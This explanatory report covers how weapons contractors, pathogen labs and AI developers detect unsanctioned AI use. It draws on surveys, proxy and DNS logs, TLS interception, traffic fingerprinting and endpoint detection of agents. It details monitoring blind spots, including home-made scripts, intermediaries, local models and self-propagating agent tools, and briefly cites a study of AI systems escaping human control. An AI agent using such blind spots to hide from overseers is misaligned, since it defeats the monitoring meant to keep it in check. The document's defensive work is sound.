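# Detecting unsanctioned frontier model use inside organisations that handle dangerous capabilities

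## What unsanctioned model use is and why it is hard to see

Unsanctioned model use means doing work with an AI model, account or tool that the employer has not approved for that work. Security staff usually call it shadow AI, after "shadow IT", the older name for hardware and software that employees adopt without their IT department's approval. In most workplaces it is minor, such as using a chatbot to tidy an email. It is more serious in organisations that handle dangerous capabilities: weapons contractors, biology facilities that work with dangerous pathogens, national laboratories, and companies that build frontier models, the most capable general AI models available at a given time. These organisations can look for it in network traffic, on work computers, in outgoing content, in the records of the companies that run the models, and in colleagues' reports. None of these sources gives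 a full view, partly because of how unsanctioned use is defined.

### Which model, which account, which data

A physicist at a weapons laboratory might paste a calculation into a public chatbot that the laboratory has never assessed. This is the easy case of unsanctioned use, because the model itself is unapproved.

Now suppose the laboratory does license that chatbot, under a contract that gives the laboratory access to the logs and forbids the provider to train on the laboratory's data. The physicist finds the work login tiresome and opens the same chatbot through a personal account. The model is approved, but none of the contract's protections apply. Use through the work account can also be unsanctioned, for example if the physicist pastes in a component drawing when the laboratory has cleared the account only for administrative text.

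Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual analysis of security data from almost a hundred contributors, reports that 67% of users accessed AI services from corporate devices through non-corporate accounts.

Approval can also apply to one person for a limited time, so a colleague who does the same thing without approval breaks the rules. Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief’s ChatGPT Use Reveals ‘Shadow AI’ Risks* (2026) reports that Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, used ChatGPT for work in the summer of 2025 under a temporary exception to the agency's block.

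Evidence that someone used AI is weak evidence that they broke a rule, and it gets weaker as approved use spreads. Fortune (2026) reported that 80,000 US Defense Department personnel were using commercial AI tools in December 2025 and that the number had grown steeply by June. An employer there learns little from seeing a connection to a model provider unless it also knows which account was used and what the exchange contained.

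### What is at stake

Defence contractors hold weapons designs, biology facilities hold protocols and results from work on pathogens, and national laboratories may hold both. AI developers hold unreleased research and model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's consent. Putting such material through an outside model can do three kinds of damage.

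The obvious risk is disclosure to a third party. According to ITPro's *You cannot manage what you do not know*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in September 2026 that a consumer AI service may store what employees give it, or use it to improve the service, unless specific privacy controls are in place. For the most sensitive material, the transfer may itself be the breach, even if nobody at the provider reads the text.

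The organisation also loses the record of who asked what. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) points out that prompts, model outputs and agent logs can count as business records. An organisation ordered to preserve documents for a lawsuit cannot preserve those held in a system it does not know about. Missing records would also hamper a security investigation. If a restricted protocol surfaced outside a laboratory, investigators would have no record of which employees had discussed it with a model or what the model had answered.

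Unsanctioned use also lets dangerous work escape review. Approved channels in these organisations usually involve human reviewers, such as a biosafety committee that reads the experimental plan, a classification officer, or a team that decides who may use an unreleased model and for what. An employee who works out a risky experiment with an outside model bypasses all of them. This can happen without any secret leaving the organisation, so a model running entirely on the employee's own machine is still a concern.

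### Who does it

Most unsanctioned users mean well. They want to finish a task and often do not know the rule. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), the largest survey on the subject, found that 56% of employees who use AI at work had at some point done so without knowing whether it was allowed. In a UK poll described in Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*, the reasons given for turning to unapproved tools included already using them in private life (41%) and having no approved option at work (28%).

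Careless users know the risk and go ahead anyway. *It & telecoms workers most likely to use shadow AI* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll by the vendor TrustedTech that gives some idea of how many there are. Among IT and telecoms staff, 73% used unapproved AI tools and 84% recognised the security or privacy risks. If both percentages share a base, as they appear to, at least 57% of these employees used unapproved tools and recognised the risks. Training that only explains the risks would teach them little.

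Some users deliberately hide their use of a model, perhaps because they fear dismissal or because their employer would stop the work itself. As far as anyone can tell, they are the rarest kind of user, but in a weapons programme or a pathogen laboratory they probably matter most.

A method that reliably finds well-meaning staff may entirely miss staff who hide their use. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a detector for Windows laptops that is intended for well-intentioned employees, who matter most by volume, and for "builders", who write their own tools without trying to hide them. It says of evaders that "an endpoint detector cannot win against a determined local administrator", where an endpoint is a device an employee works on. A detection rate measured on ordinary users is therefore weak evidence of how well a method finds people who hide their use. A fall in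 detected cases is also ambiguous, because people may have stopped or may have moved somewhere less visible.

### The routes from a person to a model

How much an employer can observe depends heavily on how the employee reaches the model.

An employee using web chat opens the model provider's page in a browser. On a work laptop, this leaves a record of the connection in the network logs and usually an entry in the browser's history. TLS, the encryption that protects most web traffic, hides the text of the chat from anyone who only monitors the connection. Most existing controls cover this route.

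Software can send requests straight to the provider through a programming interface, without a web page. A working script may be only a few dozen lines long and has no installer, so an inventory of installed products will not list it. The remaining traces are the file itself and an encrypted connection, which often passes through servers that also carry unrelated websites. Cloud companies also resell the same models under their customers' own addresses, where the traffic looks much like other cloud work.

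An **intermediary** is a service that passes requests to a model under its own name. An aggregator resells many companies' models through one interface, a gateway sits between the user and one or more providers, and a relay offers a provider's interface at a different web address. The employer's logs then record a connection to the intermediary, whichever model was used, and the person reading them may not recognise the intermediary's name.

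An **agent** is software in which a model chooses actions and tools carry them out on the computer, with the privileges of whoever started it. Agents tend to leave more traces on a machine than a chat does, including running processes and configuration files. Their actions are hard to distinguish from a developer's ordinary work, which also involves editing files, installing packages and running tests. Some agents run entirely in a provider's cloud and leave none of these traces on the laptop.

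**Local open-weight model.** Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it on a capable enough machine. Once downloaded, the model needs no outside connection, so its use leaves traces only on that machine and network monitoring will not reveal it. No data goes to a third party, but the use is still unrecorded and unreviewed.

When an employee uses a model on a private phone over a mobile network, the employer's systems have no record of it, because the traffic doesn't cross the employer's network and the employer has no software on the phone. Canale and Soulis exclude unmanaged personal devices from their detector's scope, and any technical control that runs on the employer's equipment has the same limit. That leaves the provider's records or a colleague who notices to detect the use, or a rule that keeps phones out of the room to prevent it. Verizon's account figures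 also cover only corporate devices, so they don't count this use.

Agents raise a further problem, because they can create new unapproved tools: scripts, scheduled tasks, connections to other services. Some of these call a model themselves and can go on to make more. Canale and Soulis put this into a simple equation for the stock of unapproved tools, X, from one month to the next:

X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) · X(t) + ρ · A(t)

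Here A is the number of employees using unapproved agents, and ρ is the number of tools each of them creates in a month. The organisation retires a share δ of the stock of tools each month. A share φ of the tools is agentic, and each of those creates σ new ones. If σφ is smaller than δ, the stock levels off once the number of users does. If σφ is larger, the stock grows exponentially, however few employees started it. Detection affects δ, because an organisation can deliberately retire only the tools it has found. Nobody has measured σ, as the two researchers acknowledge, and a real organisation would run into limits that the equation leaves out, so the equation is a reason to look for agents early rather than a forecast.

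One rough figure for how much organisations miss comes from a vendor's study of its own customers, which Canale and Soulis cite. It found that security teams knew of about a third of the AI in use around them. The vendor sells discovery tools, and its customers had presumably bought them because they suspected they were missing some AI use, so the exact fraction deserves little weight. The broader finding that security teams miss some AI use is more credible. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*, David Chismon of the NCSC also warned that security teams should not assume they have the full picture.

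### How common it is

Besides Gillespie and colleagues and Microsoft, several other organisations have surveyed employees. *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (Williams, 2026) reports a poll by the security vendor BlackFog. ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools* covers a survey by the National Cybersecurity Alliance and the company CybSafe. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) gives the results of a Thomson Reuters poll of professionals.

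| Source | Sponsor | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | University of Melbourne and KPMG | Employees who use AI, within a sample of 48,340 people in 47 countries | Ever used AI at work against policies or guidelines | 44% |
| Gillespie and colleagues | As above | As above | Ever avoided revealing use of AI in their work | 61% |
| Microsoft | Microsoft | 2,003 UK employees | Ever used unapproved consumer AI tools at work | 71% (51% weekly) |
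| Williams | BlackFog | 2,000 UK and US employees | Use AI tools at work that the employer has not approved | 49% |
| ASIS International | National Cybersecurity Alliance and CybSafe | AI users among 6,500 people in seven countries | Share sensitive work information with AI without the employer's knowledge | 43% |
| Butler | Thomson Reuters | Professionals across industries | Use AI tools that the organisation has not sanctioned | 34% (27% in government) |

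Much of the spread in the estimates comes from differences in what the surveys asked. Microsoft counted any unapproved consumer tool, while Gillespie and colleagues counted breaches of a policy. Only about two in five employees in the Gillespie survey said that their organisation had a policy on generative AI, and employees without one can use an unapproved tool every day without breaking a rule. Sponsorship also matters, since Microsoft sells workplace AI and BlackFog sells protection against data leaks, and both benefit from high estimates.

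The study by Gillespie and colleagues is the best of these. It used representative online panels, the full report includes the questions and answers, and the university team ran it independently of KPMG, which helped to fund it. Its two headline figures need careful reading because both count people who had done something even once. Of the 44% who had broken policy, 13 percentage points were people who had done so "rarely". The 61% who had avoided revealing their use includes people who simply didn't mention it, such as an analyst who did not tell a manager that a chatbot, quite possibly an approved one, had polished a memo. The data also date from November 2024 to January 2025, before agents were common on office computers.

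In that study, policy-breaking behaviour, such as uploading company information to public tools, was most common among employees whose organisation had banned generative AI (67%, against 33% where there was no policy). This is relevant to secure workplaces, where bans are common. Part of the gap may be definitional, since employees without a policy have fewer rules to break. Even so, the figure is hardly evidence that a ban makes monitoring unnecessary.

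Records from security software don't depend on what people will admit to. Verizon found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on corporate devices, "authorized or not", up from 15% a year earlier. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), presents the 45% as unapproved use, which the report does not support. Data loss prevention software, which inspects outgoing content for sensitive material, provides more useful evidence here, with 858,440 events involving generative AI tools. Source code was the most common type of content. Research and technical documentation appeared in 3.2% of policy violations, or roughly 27,000 cases if that share holds across all the events.

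IBM's annual study of data breaches reports the most alarming trend in shadow AI, but has the weakest evidence for it. The Ponemon Institute conducted the study for IBM (2026) among 602 organisations that had each suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. The reported share involving shadow AI rose to 43%, from 20% the year before. It is unclear what this share measures, because Cybersecurity Dive (2026) describes the 43% as a share of security incidents, while ComplexDiscovery at one point describes it as a share of the sample. The sample is not statistical and its members change every year, which may explain some of the increase. Only 29% of these organisations ran regular audits for unsanctioned AI, and the rest may well have had incidents they never traced to it.

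None of these surveys gives a figure for high-risk organisations as a group, or for weapons contractors, pathogen laboratories, national laboratories or AI developers separately. The closest evidence is Butler's 27% for government professionals and a category in the study by Gillespie and colleagues that combines government, public administration, defence and safety. Employees in that category were among the least likely to use AI at work. Once the researchers accounted for how often people used AI, however, they found no difference between industries in inappropriate or complacent use. This suggests that working for the state does not make AI users more careful, but the evidence is weak because the category is broad and the researchers did not sample it to be representative. A dedicated survey would help, but it would probably underestimate use because employees who could lose a security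 clearance have more reason than most to answer "never".

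## Monitoring the network

Most organisations that look for unsanctioned use start with the network, because their firewalls, name servers and web proxies already log connections for ordinary security reasons. Searching those logs for AI services takes little effort. The logs are a good record of which service a work computer contacted, but poor evidence of whether the contact broke a rule.

### One request, from laptop to model

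Suppose a chemist at a defence contractor opens a chatbot on a work laptop in the office, pastes in two paragraphs of a test report and asks for a summary.

The laptop first needs the numerical address of the chatbot's site. It sends the site's name to a name server, which finds the address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names, and returns it. If the employer runs the name server, its log now contains the time, the laptop's own address and the site's name. This is weak evidence of use, since a laptop may look up a name merely because a web page links to it. The laptop also stores the answer for a while, so the number of lookups does not show how many questions the chemist asked.

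The laptop then opens a connection and begins a TLS handshake, in which the two computers agree on encryption keys. One server may host many sites, so the opening message, called the ClientHello, normally includes the site's name unencrypted, and a firewall can read it. The details of the handshake also vary with the software that sends it, and Canale and Soulis note that fingerprints of these details characterise the program library behind a connection. These fingerprints may help to tell a script from a browser.

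In many organisations, the laptop reaches the internet through a web proxy, a server that makes connections on behalf of employees' computers and logs each one. The log would show the chemist's request as a few kilobytes sent and a small amount of data returned slowly. A 40-megabyte upload would stand out, but the log would not show whether it was a design file or holiday photographs.

Discovery software then compares the log entries with a catalogue of cloud services. Microsoft's catalogue lists more than 31,000 services and scores them on more than 90 risk factors. In a product demonstration, Microsoft put the total at over 34,000, including more than 1,000 generative AI services. For each match, the software reports how many people used the service, from how many IP addresses, and how much data they exchanged with it. Microsoft's more detailed views of a service work only with firewalls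 and proxies that log the full web address.

The last step is to connect the entry to a person. If employees sign in to the proxy, the entry contains a user name. Otherwise an analyst has to find out which machine held that network address at the time, and then who was signed in to it. Shared workstations, which are common in laboratories, make this unreliable. The employer may also prefer not to see names at first. According to Microsoft's *What are the differences in discovery capabilities*, the company's tools can anonymise the logs, which lets an analyst study the overall pattern before anyone decides to identify individuals.

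| Question | Name-lookup log | Proxy log without decryption | Proxy log with decryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which service? | Name of the site | Name of the site | Full web address |
| When, and how much? | Time of the lookup | Time, duration, bytes each way | The same, for each request |
| Whose computer? | Device address | User name or device address | User name or device address |
| Which account at the provider? | No | No | Usually |
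| Which prompt and files? | No | No | Yes, if the proxy keeps them |

Without decryption, the contractor can establish that the chemist's laptop exchanged a small amount of data with an AI service at a certain time. If the contractor licenses that service, the log entry may look the same whether the chemist used the work account or a personal one. Exceptions also complicate monitoring. An early chatbot policy of the US General Services Administration (GSA) blocks outside models from the agency's network and devices but lets staff request access for research and for non-sensitive uses. An analyst there would have to check each connection against the list of approved requests.

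### Decrypting the traffic

The employer has to decrypt the connection to see the account and the prompt. *Passive, Transparent, and Selective TLS Decryption for Network Security Monitoring* (2021) describes an intercepting proxy as the most popular way to do this.

A website normally proves its identity with a certificate signed by a certificate authority that browsers trust. The employer sets up its own certificate authority and installs it on every computer it manages. When the chemist's browser tries to reach the chatbot, the proxy answers in the chatbot's place. It creates a certificate in the chatbot's name and signs it with the employer's authority. The browser accepts the certificate and sets up an encrypted connection to the proxy, which opens a second encrypted connection to the real chatbot. The text is unencrypted at the proxy, so the employer can log it, run content-matching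 software on it, or add a header that some providers use to admit only company accounts. Whether this is legal depends on the country.

Interception creates a security risk because the proxy, rather than the browser, checks the chatbot's certificate, and it may do so badly. Waked, Mannan and Youssef (2018) built a set of tests for such products in *The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances*. They pointed out that a single appliance may serve hundreds to thousands of computers, so one flaw can weaken security across the organisation. The 2021 paper describes an overwhelming consensus among researchers that interception significantly weakens the connections it touches.

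Attackers use the same technique. *TLS Proxies* (O'Neill, Ruoti and colleagues, 2014) reports on 15.2 million certificate tests, run through online advertisements, that found a proxy in about 1 of every 250 connections. Most appeared benign, but more than 3,600 cases came from eight malware products, and some other proxies weakened users' security without their knowledge. The 1 in 250 figure is out of date, since later work covered by the 2021 paper found roughly ten times as much interception as earlier estimates had suggested.

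In November 2019 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published an advisory on TLS inspection, which CISA's *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory* (2019) recommended to administrators. In passages quoted in Schneier on Security's *The NSA Warns of TLS Inspection* (2019), the NSA names the employer's certificate authority as the primary risk. An intruder who gains control of it can sign malicious code and issue certificates that every managed computer will accept. The NSA added that mitigations exist.

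At a weapons contractor or a pathogen laboratory, the proxy would also become one of the most attractive targets for attackers, since it handles readable copies of much of what employees send out. Many such organisations already intercept traffic to look for malware, so also looking for AI use adds little risk. Those that do not yet intercept traffic would take on more new risk. They could limit it by decrypting only connections to services in their AI catalogue, but traffic to unlisted services would stay encrypted. Some applications also accept only their provider's own certificate, so the proxy must either block their traffic or let it through unread.

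*Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, covers interception and an alternative called passive decryption. In passive decryption, a monitoring system obtains the session keys and decrypts a copy of the traffic, leaving the original connection intact. This method suits traffic to the organisation's own servers, where the organisation controls the keys. For an outside chatbot, the monitoring system would have to get the keys from the employee's computer.

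### What Encrypted Client Hello changes

Employers that do not decrypt traffic depend heavily on the readable site name in the ClientHello. Older monitoring tools could also read the server's certificate, but TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, encrypts it. Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), which became a proposed internet standard in March 2026, hides the site name too.

*TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) describes how a browser can hide the name of the site it is contacting. The company that hosts the site publishes an encryption key, usually through DNS. The browser then prepares two versions of its opening message. The inner version contains the real site name and is encrypted with the published key. The outer version is readable and contains only a public name belonging to the hosting company. A firewall can read that public name but cannot identify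 which of the company's sites the browser is contacting. In the standard, the sites that look alike from outside are called an anonymity set.

Even when ECH hides the site's name, the firewall can still record the server's IP address, which identifies the AI company if no one else uses that address. The DNS lookup also reveals the name unless the computer encrypts its lookups too. ECH conceals the most when a large hosting company serves the AI site from the same addresses as thousands of unrelated sites. ECH in a connection is not suspicious by itself, because browsers without a key for a site may send a dummy version of it.

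ECH should be a fairly small problem on computers that the employer manages. Rescorla and colleagues note that an enterprise can turn it off through its device settings, if the browser honours them. An intercepting proxy can also work. It ignores the encrypted part and answers as though the browser had asked for the public name. If the browser is configured to accept the proxy's certificate for that name, it can then retry without ECH. ECH is a bigger problem for an employer that relies on monitoring traffic from devices it does not control.

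### What the logs leave out

A catalogue can match only the services it lists. By default, Microsoft's software cannot discover an unlisted app, although an administrator can add one by hand. AI services are particularly hard to list because users can reach the same models in so many ways. Of the 184 endpoint entries in the catalogue that Canale and Soulis compiled, 50 belong to model providers and 28 to web assistants such as ChatGPT. Another 69 belong to aggregators, gateways, relays and companies that host open-weight models. A security team that watches only for well-known services would miss most of these 69. The catalogue also includes only publicly known relays, and a private relay would look like any other unfamiliar website.

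Catalogues also go out of date quickly. An earlier version of Canale and Soulis's catalogue lacked one of the address ranges that Anthropic documents for its API. A security team can partly compensate by reviewing destinations that aren't in the catalogue, starting with those that are new or have many users, but this takes an analyst's time and works badly for a service that only one employee uses.

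Even a correct match doesn't identify the program behind the connection. If the contractor has approved one application that calls a provider's model, an unapproved script calling the same provider from the same laptop looks the same in the log. This limit matters more as agents spread, because developers' machines increasingly have both approved and unapproved software of this kind on them.

Shared hosting causes both false positives and false negatives. When an AI service shares its servers with unrelated sites, an IP address alone may be weak evidence that someone used the service. Some sites also offer AI alongside other material. Canale and Soulis mark eight of their entries as shared for this reason, including Hugging Face, where people download models, datasets and documentation.

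Laptops spend much of their time on home and hotel networks, where the office firewall can't record their traffic. The employer can install software that sends all of a laptop's traffic through the company proxy wherever it is used, and Microsoft's discovery tool collects signals directly from enrolled computers and phones. These tools mostly solve the problem for managed devices.

A local open-weight model appears in the logs at most once, when the employee downloads it. Model files are usually several gigabytes, so the logs might contain one large transfer, perhaps from a shared site, and then nothing for months of use.

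### DeepSeek in US government networks, January 2025

The US Defense Department's experience with DeepSeek in early 2025 illustrates these limits. In January the Chinese company attracted worldwide attention with a free chatbot built on its own models. Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon Staff Used DeepSeek's Chatbot for Days Before Block* (2025) reports that department employees connected their work computers to DeepSeek's Chinese servers for at least two days. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, moved to block the site late on Tuesday 28 January.

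Two days is quick for a large bureaucracy, but it was too slow to prevent the use. A blocklist fails this way whenever a new service becomes popular before someone adds it to the list. The alternative, blocking every unapproved destination, would have stopped the connections on the first day, but it makes work difficult for staff who need the open web.

On 10 February four senators wrote to the Pentagon's acting chief information officer. In their letter, reproduced in *Budd Leads Bipartisan Inquiry Into Chinese DeepSeek on Pentagon Devices* by Senator Ted Budd's office, they asked how many employees had connected to DeepSeek from work computers or mobile devices. Proxy logs could provide much of that information, at least for computers on the department's networks. The senators also asked whether Chinese servers had been able to take sensitive information. Without decrypted content, logs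 show only how much data was sent, which sets an upper limit on the loss but doesn't show what was taken. The senators also asked what action the department had taken over the employees involved. To answer that fairly, the department would need to know who they were and whether each had broken a rule in force at the time.

Among civilian departments, the Agriculture Department logged one blocked attempt to reach DeepSeek. Almost nobody may have tried, or people may have used devices and connections outside the log. The Transportation Department struggled to block every address. Even if a department had blocked all of DeepSeek's own addresses, people could still have reached its models through other companies that host them. For instance, one of the traffic studies below tested DeepSeek's R1 model from both DeepSeek and Microsoft.

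### Inferring use from encrypted traffic

Researchers have tried to recover some of what encryption hides by studying the rhythm of the traffic. The raw material is a trace, which for an exchange of *n* packets is the list

F = {(tᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)}, for i = 1, …, n

where t is the time at which a packet passed, s its size and d its direction. A trace contains none of the text.

Traces from language models are unusually informative because many services send each token, a word or piece of a word, to the user as soon as the model generates it. TLS encrypts the token but adds only a constant to its length, so longer tokens produce larger packets. The gaps between packets depend on how fast the model generates text. In earlier work that Canale and Soulis cite, researchers used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and to infer the topic of 53%.

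Researchers mostly present these methods as attacks on users' privacy. An employer watching its own network is in the same position as the attacker, so the results also indicate what an employer could do without decryption.

**Which model?** Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, built what they describe as the first public benchmark to cover both individual chats and teams of agents. For the chats, they wrote 60 prompts in six categories, such as summarisation and code generation, and sent each one 100 times to each of 10 models, which makes 60,000 interactions. They then trained a classifier on statistics of the traces and measured its balanced accuracy:

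BA = (1/C) · Σ TPᵢ / (TPᵢ + FNᵢ)

C is the number of possible answers, here 10 models. TPᵢ counts the traces from model *i* that the classifier labels correctly, and FNᵢ counts those it assigns to some other model. Each fraction is the share of one model's traces that the classifier gets right, and balanced accuracy is the average of those shares. Random guessing would score 10%.

The paper's headline results are 97.7% for identifying the model and 76.7% for identifying the category of prompt. Its detailed results are lower, at 95.7% for the model and 65% to 67% for the category, where guessing would score 16.7%. The category classifier was tested on prompts that were not in its training data, and it did best when it used only the model's response, so it was not simply measuring the length of each question.

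Most of the information about the model came from bursts, which are runs of consecutive packets in one direction. Burst statistics alone gave 94.2%. This reliance on bursts is encouraging for use outside the laboratory, because *MINT* (2026), a measurement study of generative AI traffic, found that burst structure depends on the application and not on the network the user connects through.

The other test conditions were much easier than those on an office network. The researchers ran 10 open-weight models, most of them small, on their own server, using software that streamed each piece of text separately. None was a commercial frontier model running on a provider's infrastructure. The size of the smallest burst in a response barely varied within a model but took eight different values across the ten. The researchers think this may come from records that the serving software adds, so the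 classifier may have partly learned the quirks of one installation. They describe the result as a fingerprint of the whole deployed system, so a provider's software update could make it obsolete.

The test was also closed, meaning that every trace came from one of the 10 models and the classifier had to choose among them. On a real network nearly all traffic comes from something else, and balanced accuracy in a closed test does not measure how often video calls or software updates would set off an alarm. Accuracy fell only from 98.5% to 92.2% when the researchers enlarged the set of models from 5 to 20, but from 93.2% to 69.5% when they changed the wording around the prompts. Since employees word their prompts in many different ways, 69.5% is probably the better guide to accuracy in practice.

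An employer would rarely need this method for a direct connection, because the destination already reveals the provider. It would be most useful for traffic through intermediaries or to shared hosting, where the destination does not reveal the provider, but the benchmark tested neither.

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether classifiers could tell if a conversation was about one particular sensitive subject, which is closer to what a security officer would want to know. The researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and put each version to 28 commercial models 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. The classifiers separated the two groups very well, scoring at least 98% for 13 of the 28 models and 71% for the least exposed. The score summarises the trade-off between precision, the share of flagged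 conversations that are really about the topic, and recall, the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags.

Sensitive conversations are rare, so they also projected the results to a network with 10,000 innocent conversations for each real one. For 17 models they report 100% precision at a recall of 20%, which would mean catching a fifth of the real conversations with no false alarms at all. This needs a closer look. If R is recall, f is the false positive rate (the share of innocent conversations flagged) and N is the number of innocent conversations per real one, then

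precision = R / (R + N · f)

When N is 10,000, tiny changes in f have a large effect on precision. For four of the models, reported precision drops from 100% to 10.5% when recall rises to 50%. The formula gives 10.5% if the classifier raised one false alarm among about 2,340 innocent conversations. That number is a fifth of the Quora questions, so it is very probably the size of the test set. If so, "100%" means that the classifier raised no false alarms in about 2,340 innocent conversations. At the usual 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a true false positive rate as high as 1 in 800. At that rate and 20% recall, precision would be under 2%, and the classifier would flag more than 60 innocent conversations for every real one. McDonald and Bar Or do warn that the projection is an extrapolation and ask for a conservative reading.

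Providers have also been fixing this leak, which makes the method less useful to employers. The researchers began notifying them in June 2025, and by November OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft had deployed fixes, while others declined or did not reply. All the published results predate the fixes. One fix pads each piece of text with random characters, and another sends several tokens together. Neither eliminates the leak. In tests on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, padding lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9%, and batches of five tokens lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%. Even so, McDonald and Bar Or judge that padding probably removes the practical risk under current techniques.

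Agents produce more varied network traffic than chats because they search, run code and wait for other services between messages. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentPrint, a system that uses these patterns to identify agents. The researchers collected traffic from 50 customised agents on OpenAI's ChatGPT service and trained a classifier to identify which one was in use. It reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.866. When they added agents that were not in the training data, the median score for the 50 known ones stayed above 0.80. This test is fairer than one limited to known agents, though the unfamiliar traffic still came from agents. The researchers also assumed that a user talks to one agent at a time and that its traffic can be separated from all other web activity, which is seldom true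 of a work laptop.

Pouryousef and colleagues found a similar pattern when several agents work together. Their classifier used the whole team's traffic to identify which of 10 kinds of task the team was doing, with about 85% balanced accuracy. Accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when they trained it on one way of organising the team and tested it on another. Employees who build their own agents will organise them in ways that no training set contains.

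AgentPrint also showed that the method can reveal personal information about people who have done nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues used the mix of agents that each of 49 volunteers preferred to guess the person's occupation from 12 groups, and the correct group was among their top three guesses 69% of the time. An employer already knows its staff's occupations, but the researchers warn that the same approach might expose health conditions or political views. The detector also needs a separate trained model for each service, loses accuracy when the service changes and gives only a probability, so a match is at best a reason to look more closely at a particular computer.

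## Looking for AI software on employees' computers

Network logs can show that a laptop contacted an AI service, but not which program made the contact. The laptop's operating system keeps a table of open connections and the program using each one, and it records which user started that program. A sensor on the laptop can therefore distinguish an approved application from an unapproved script that calls the same provider. The sensor can also find a model that runs on the laptop itself, and it still works when the laptop is away from the office.

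Many employers can already do a basic search for AI software because their security products keep an inventory of the software on each computer. The products build it from installation records and files on disk, and refresh it every few hours. An inventory finds known products well, but it does not show whether anyone uses them, and it omits anything without an installer. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's study of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server, a program that connects an agent to files or outside services. Some of these servers were missing from the employers' central inventories.

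### Six layers of evidence

Canale and Soulis sort the traces that AI software leaves on a Windows laptop into six layers. On one workstation, they compared Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, with an agent they wrote themselves. Their agent is a short Python script that contacts Anthropic's service and runs commands through a shell, the program that carries out typed commands.

| Layer | What it includes | Claude Code | Home-made script |
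|---|---|---|---|
| Software identity | Program name, install path, publisher's digital signature | Known install path | Nothing (only Python's own name) |
| Running processes | Command lines, and other programs that the program starts | Runs two kinds of shell | Runs a shell |
| Network | Open connections and the service at the other end | Connected to Anthropic | Connected to Anthropic |
| Installation | Installed programs, packages, editor extensions | An editor extension, a package and a launcher | Nothing |
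| Configuration | Settings folders, MCP servers, downloaded models | Settings and data folders | Nothing |
| History | Windows' records of past programs, dates on history folders | Recent activity in its project history | Nothing |

Claude Code left evidence in all six layers. The script left evidence in only two, and that evidence disappears when the script stops. Windows may keep a record that Python ran, but Python runs for many ordinary reasons. Desktop assistants and AI code editors leave traces much as Claude Code does, while MCP servers and other supporting programs leave traces more like the script's. A biologist who installs a desktop assistant is therefore easy to find weeks later, but if a colleague sends the same protocol to the same model with thirty lines of Python, the sensor can detect it only while the code is running.

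### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Security software has long caught unknown malware by its behaviour, for example when a document editor starts a shell. AI agents may be hard to distinguish from ordinary software this way, because a lot of ordinary software also holds a connection to a remote service and runs commands between messages. For example, installing a package with npm, a standard tool for JavaScript, starts a program that downloads files over an encrypted connection and runs shells.

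Canale and Soulis make the problem precise. They describe a running program *p* by two sets of features:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

Here β is the set of a program's behaviours, such as the processes it starts and the number and timing of its connections, and ι is the set of names of the software and the services it contacts. Two programs *a* and *b* are **behavioural twins** if β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b). Suppose *a* is an AI agent that contacts a model between commands, while *b* runs the same commands on the same schedule but contacts a catalogue of software packages. A detector that uses only β receives the same input for both, so it either misses *a* or wrongly flags *b*.

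The two researchers themselves call this statement trivial. Its importance depends on how many ordinary programs are nearly twins, and a developer's computer seems to have plenty. A simple behavioural rule they ran on their own workstation flagged the VS Code editor and Explorer, the program behind the Windows desktop, because both hold encrypted connections and start shells. An office laptop in a pathogen laboratory presumably has fewer such programs, so the rule might raise fewer false alarms there, but nobody has tested this.

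Canale and Soulis state that the argument applies only to exact twins, and that real agents may differ from other automation in ways their simple rules leave out. Models stream text in a recognisable rhythm, which the traffic studies exploited, and an agent may run its next command just after a response ends. A detector that used this timing might find agents without knowing which service they contact. Canale and Soulis leave this to future work.

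*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of public evidence of AI systems that have escaped human control, includes an interview with an engineer who was more pessimistic. The engineer considered it futile to look for technical differences between agents and people, because agents increasingly use the same devices and interfaces as people do. This is one person's opinion, and it concerns a harder problem than an employer faces. An employer mainly needs to know whether a tool is approved, and the tool's name is more useful for that than its behaviour.

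### Combining behaviour and identity

Canale and Soulis's open-source program, Agent Detector, uses both. Once an hour it checks a Windows laptop's running programs, connections, settings and history against a catalogue of 39 AI tools and the AI service addresses described in the previous section. Its main rule for unlisted agents flags any program connected to a known AI service with a shell running beneath it. For each tool and user, it reports the tool's status (active, recent, installed or leftover), how confident the match is, and whether the employer has approved the tool. It can also show the user a notice when it finds an unapproved tool.

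An Agent Detector scan takes about 154 milliseconds, which adds up to less than ten seconds of processor time a day. The software does not read prompts or documents, but its hourly findings accumulate into a timeline of when each person works with an agent. It ignores browser connections, leaving them to the employer's web proxy, so it does not cover ordinary web chat.

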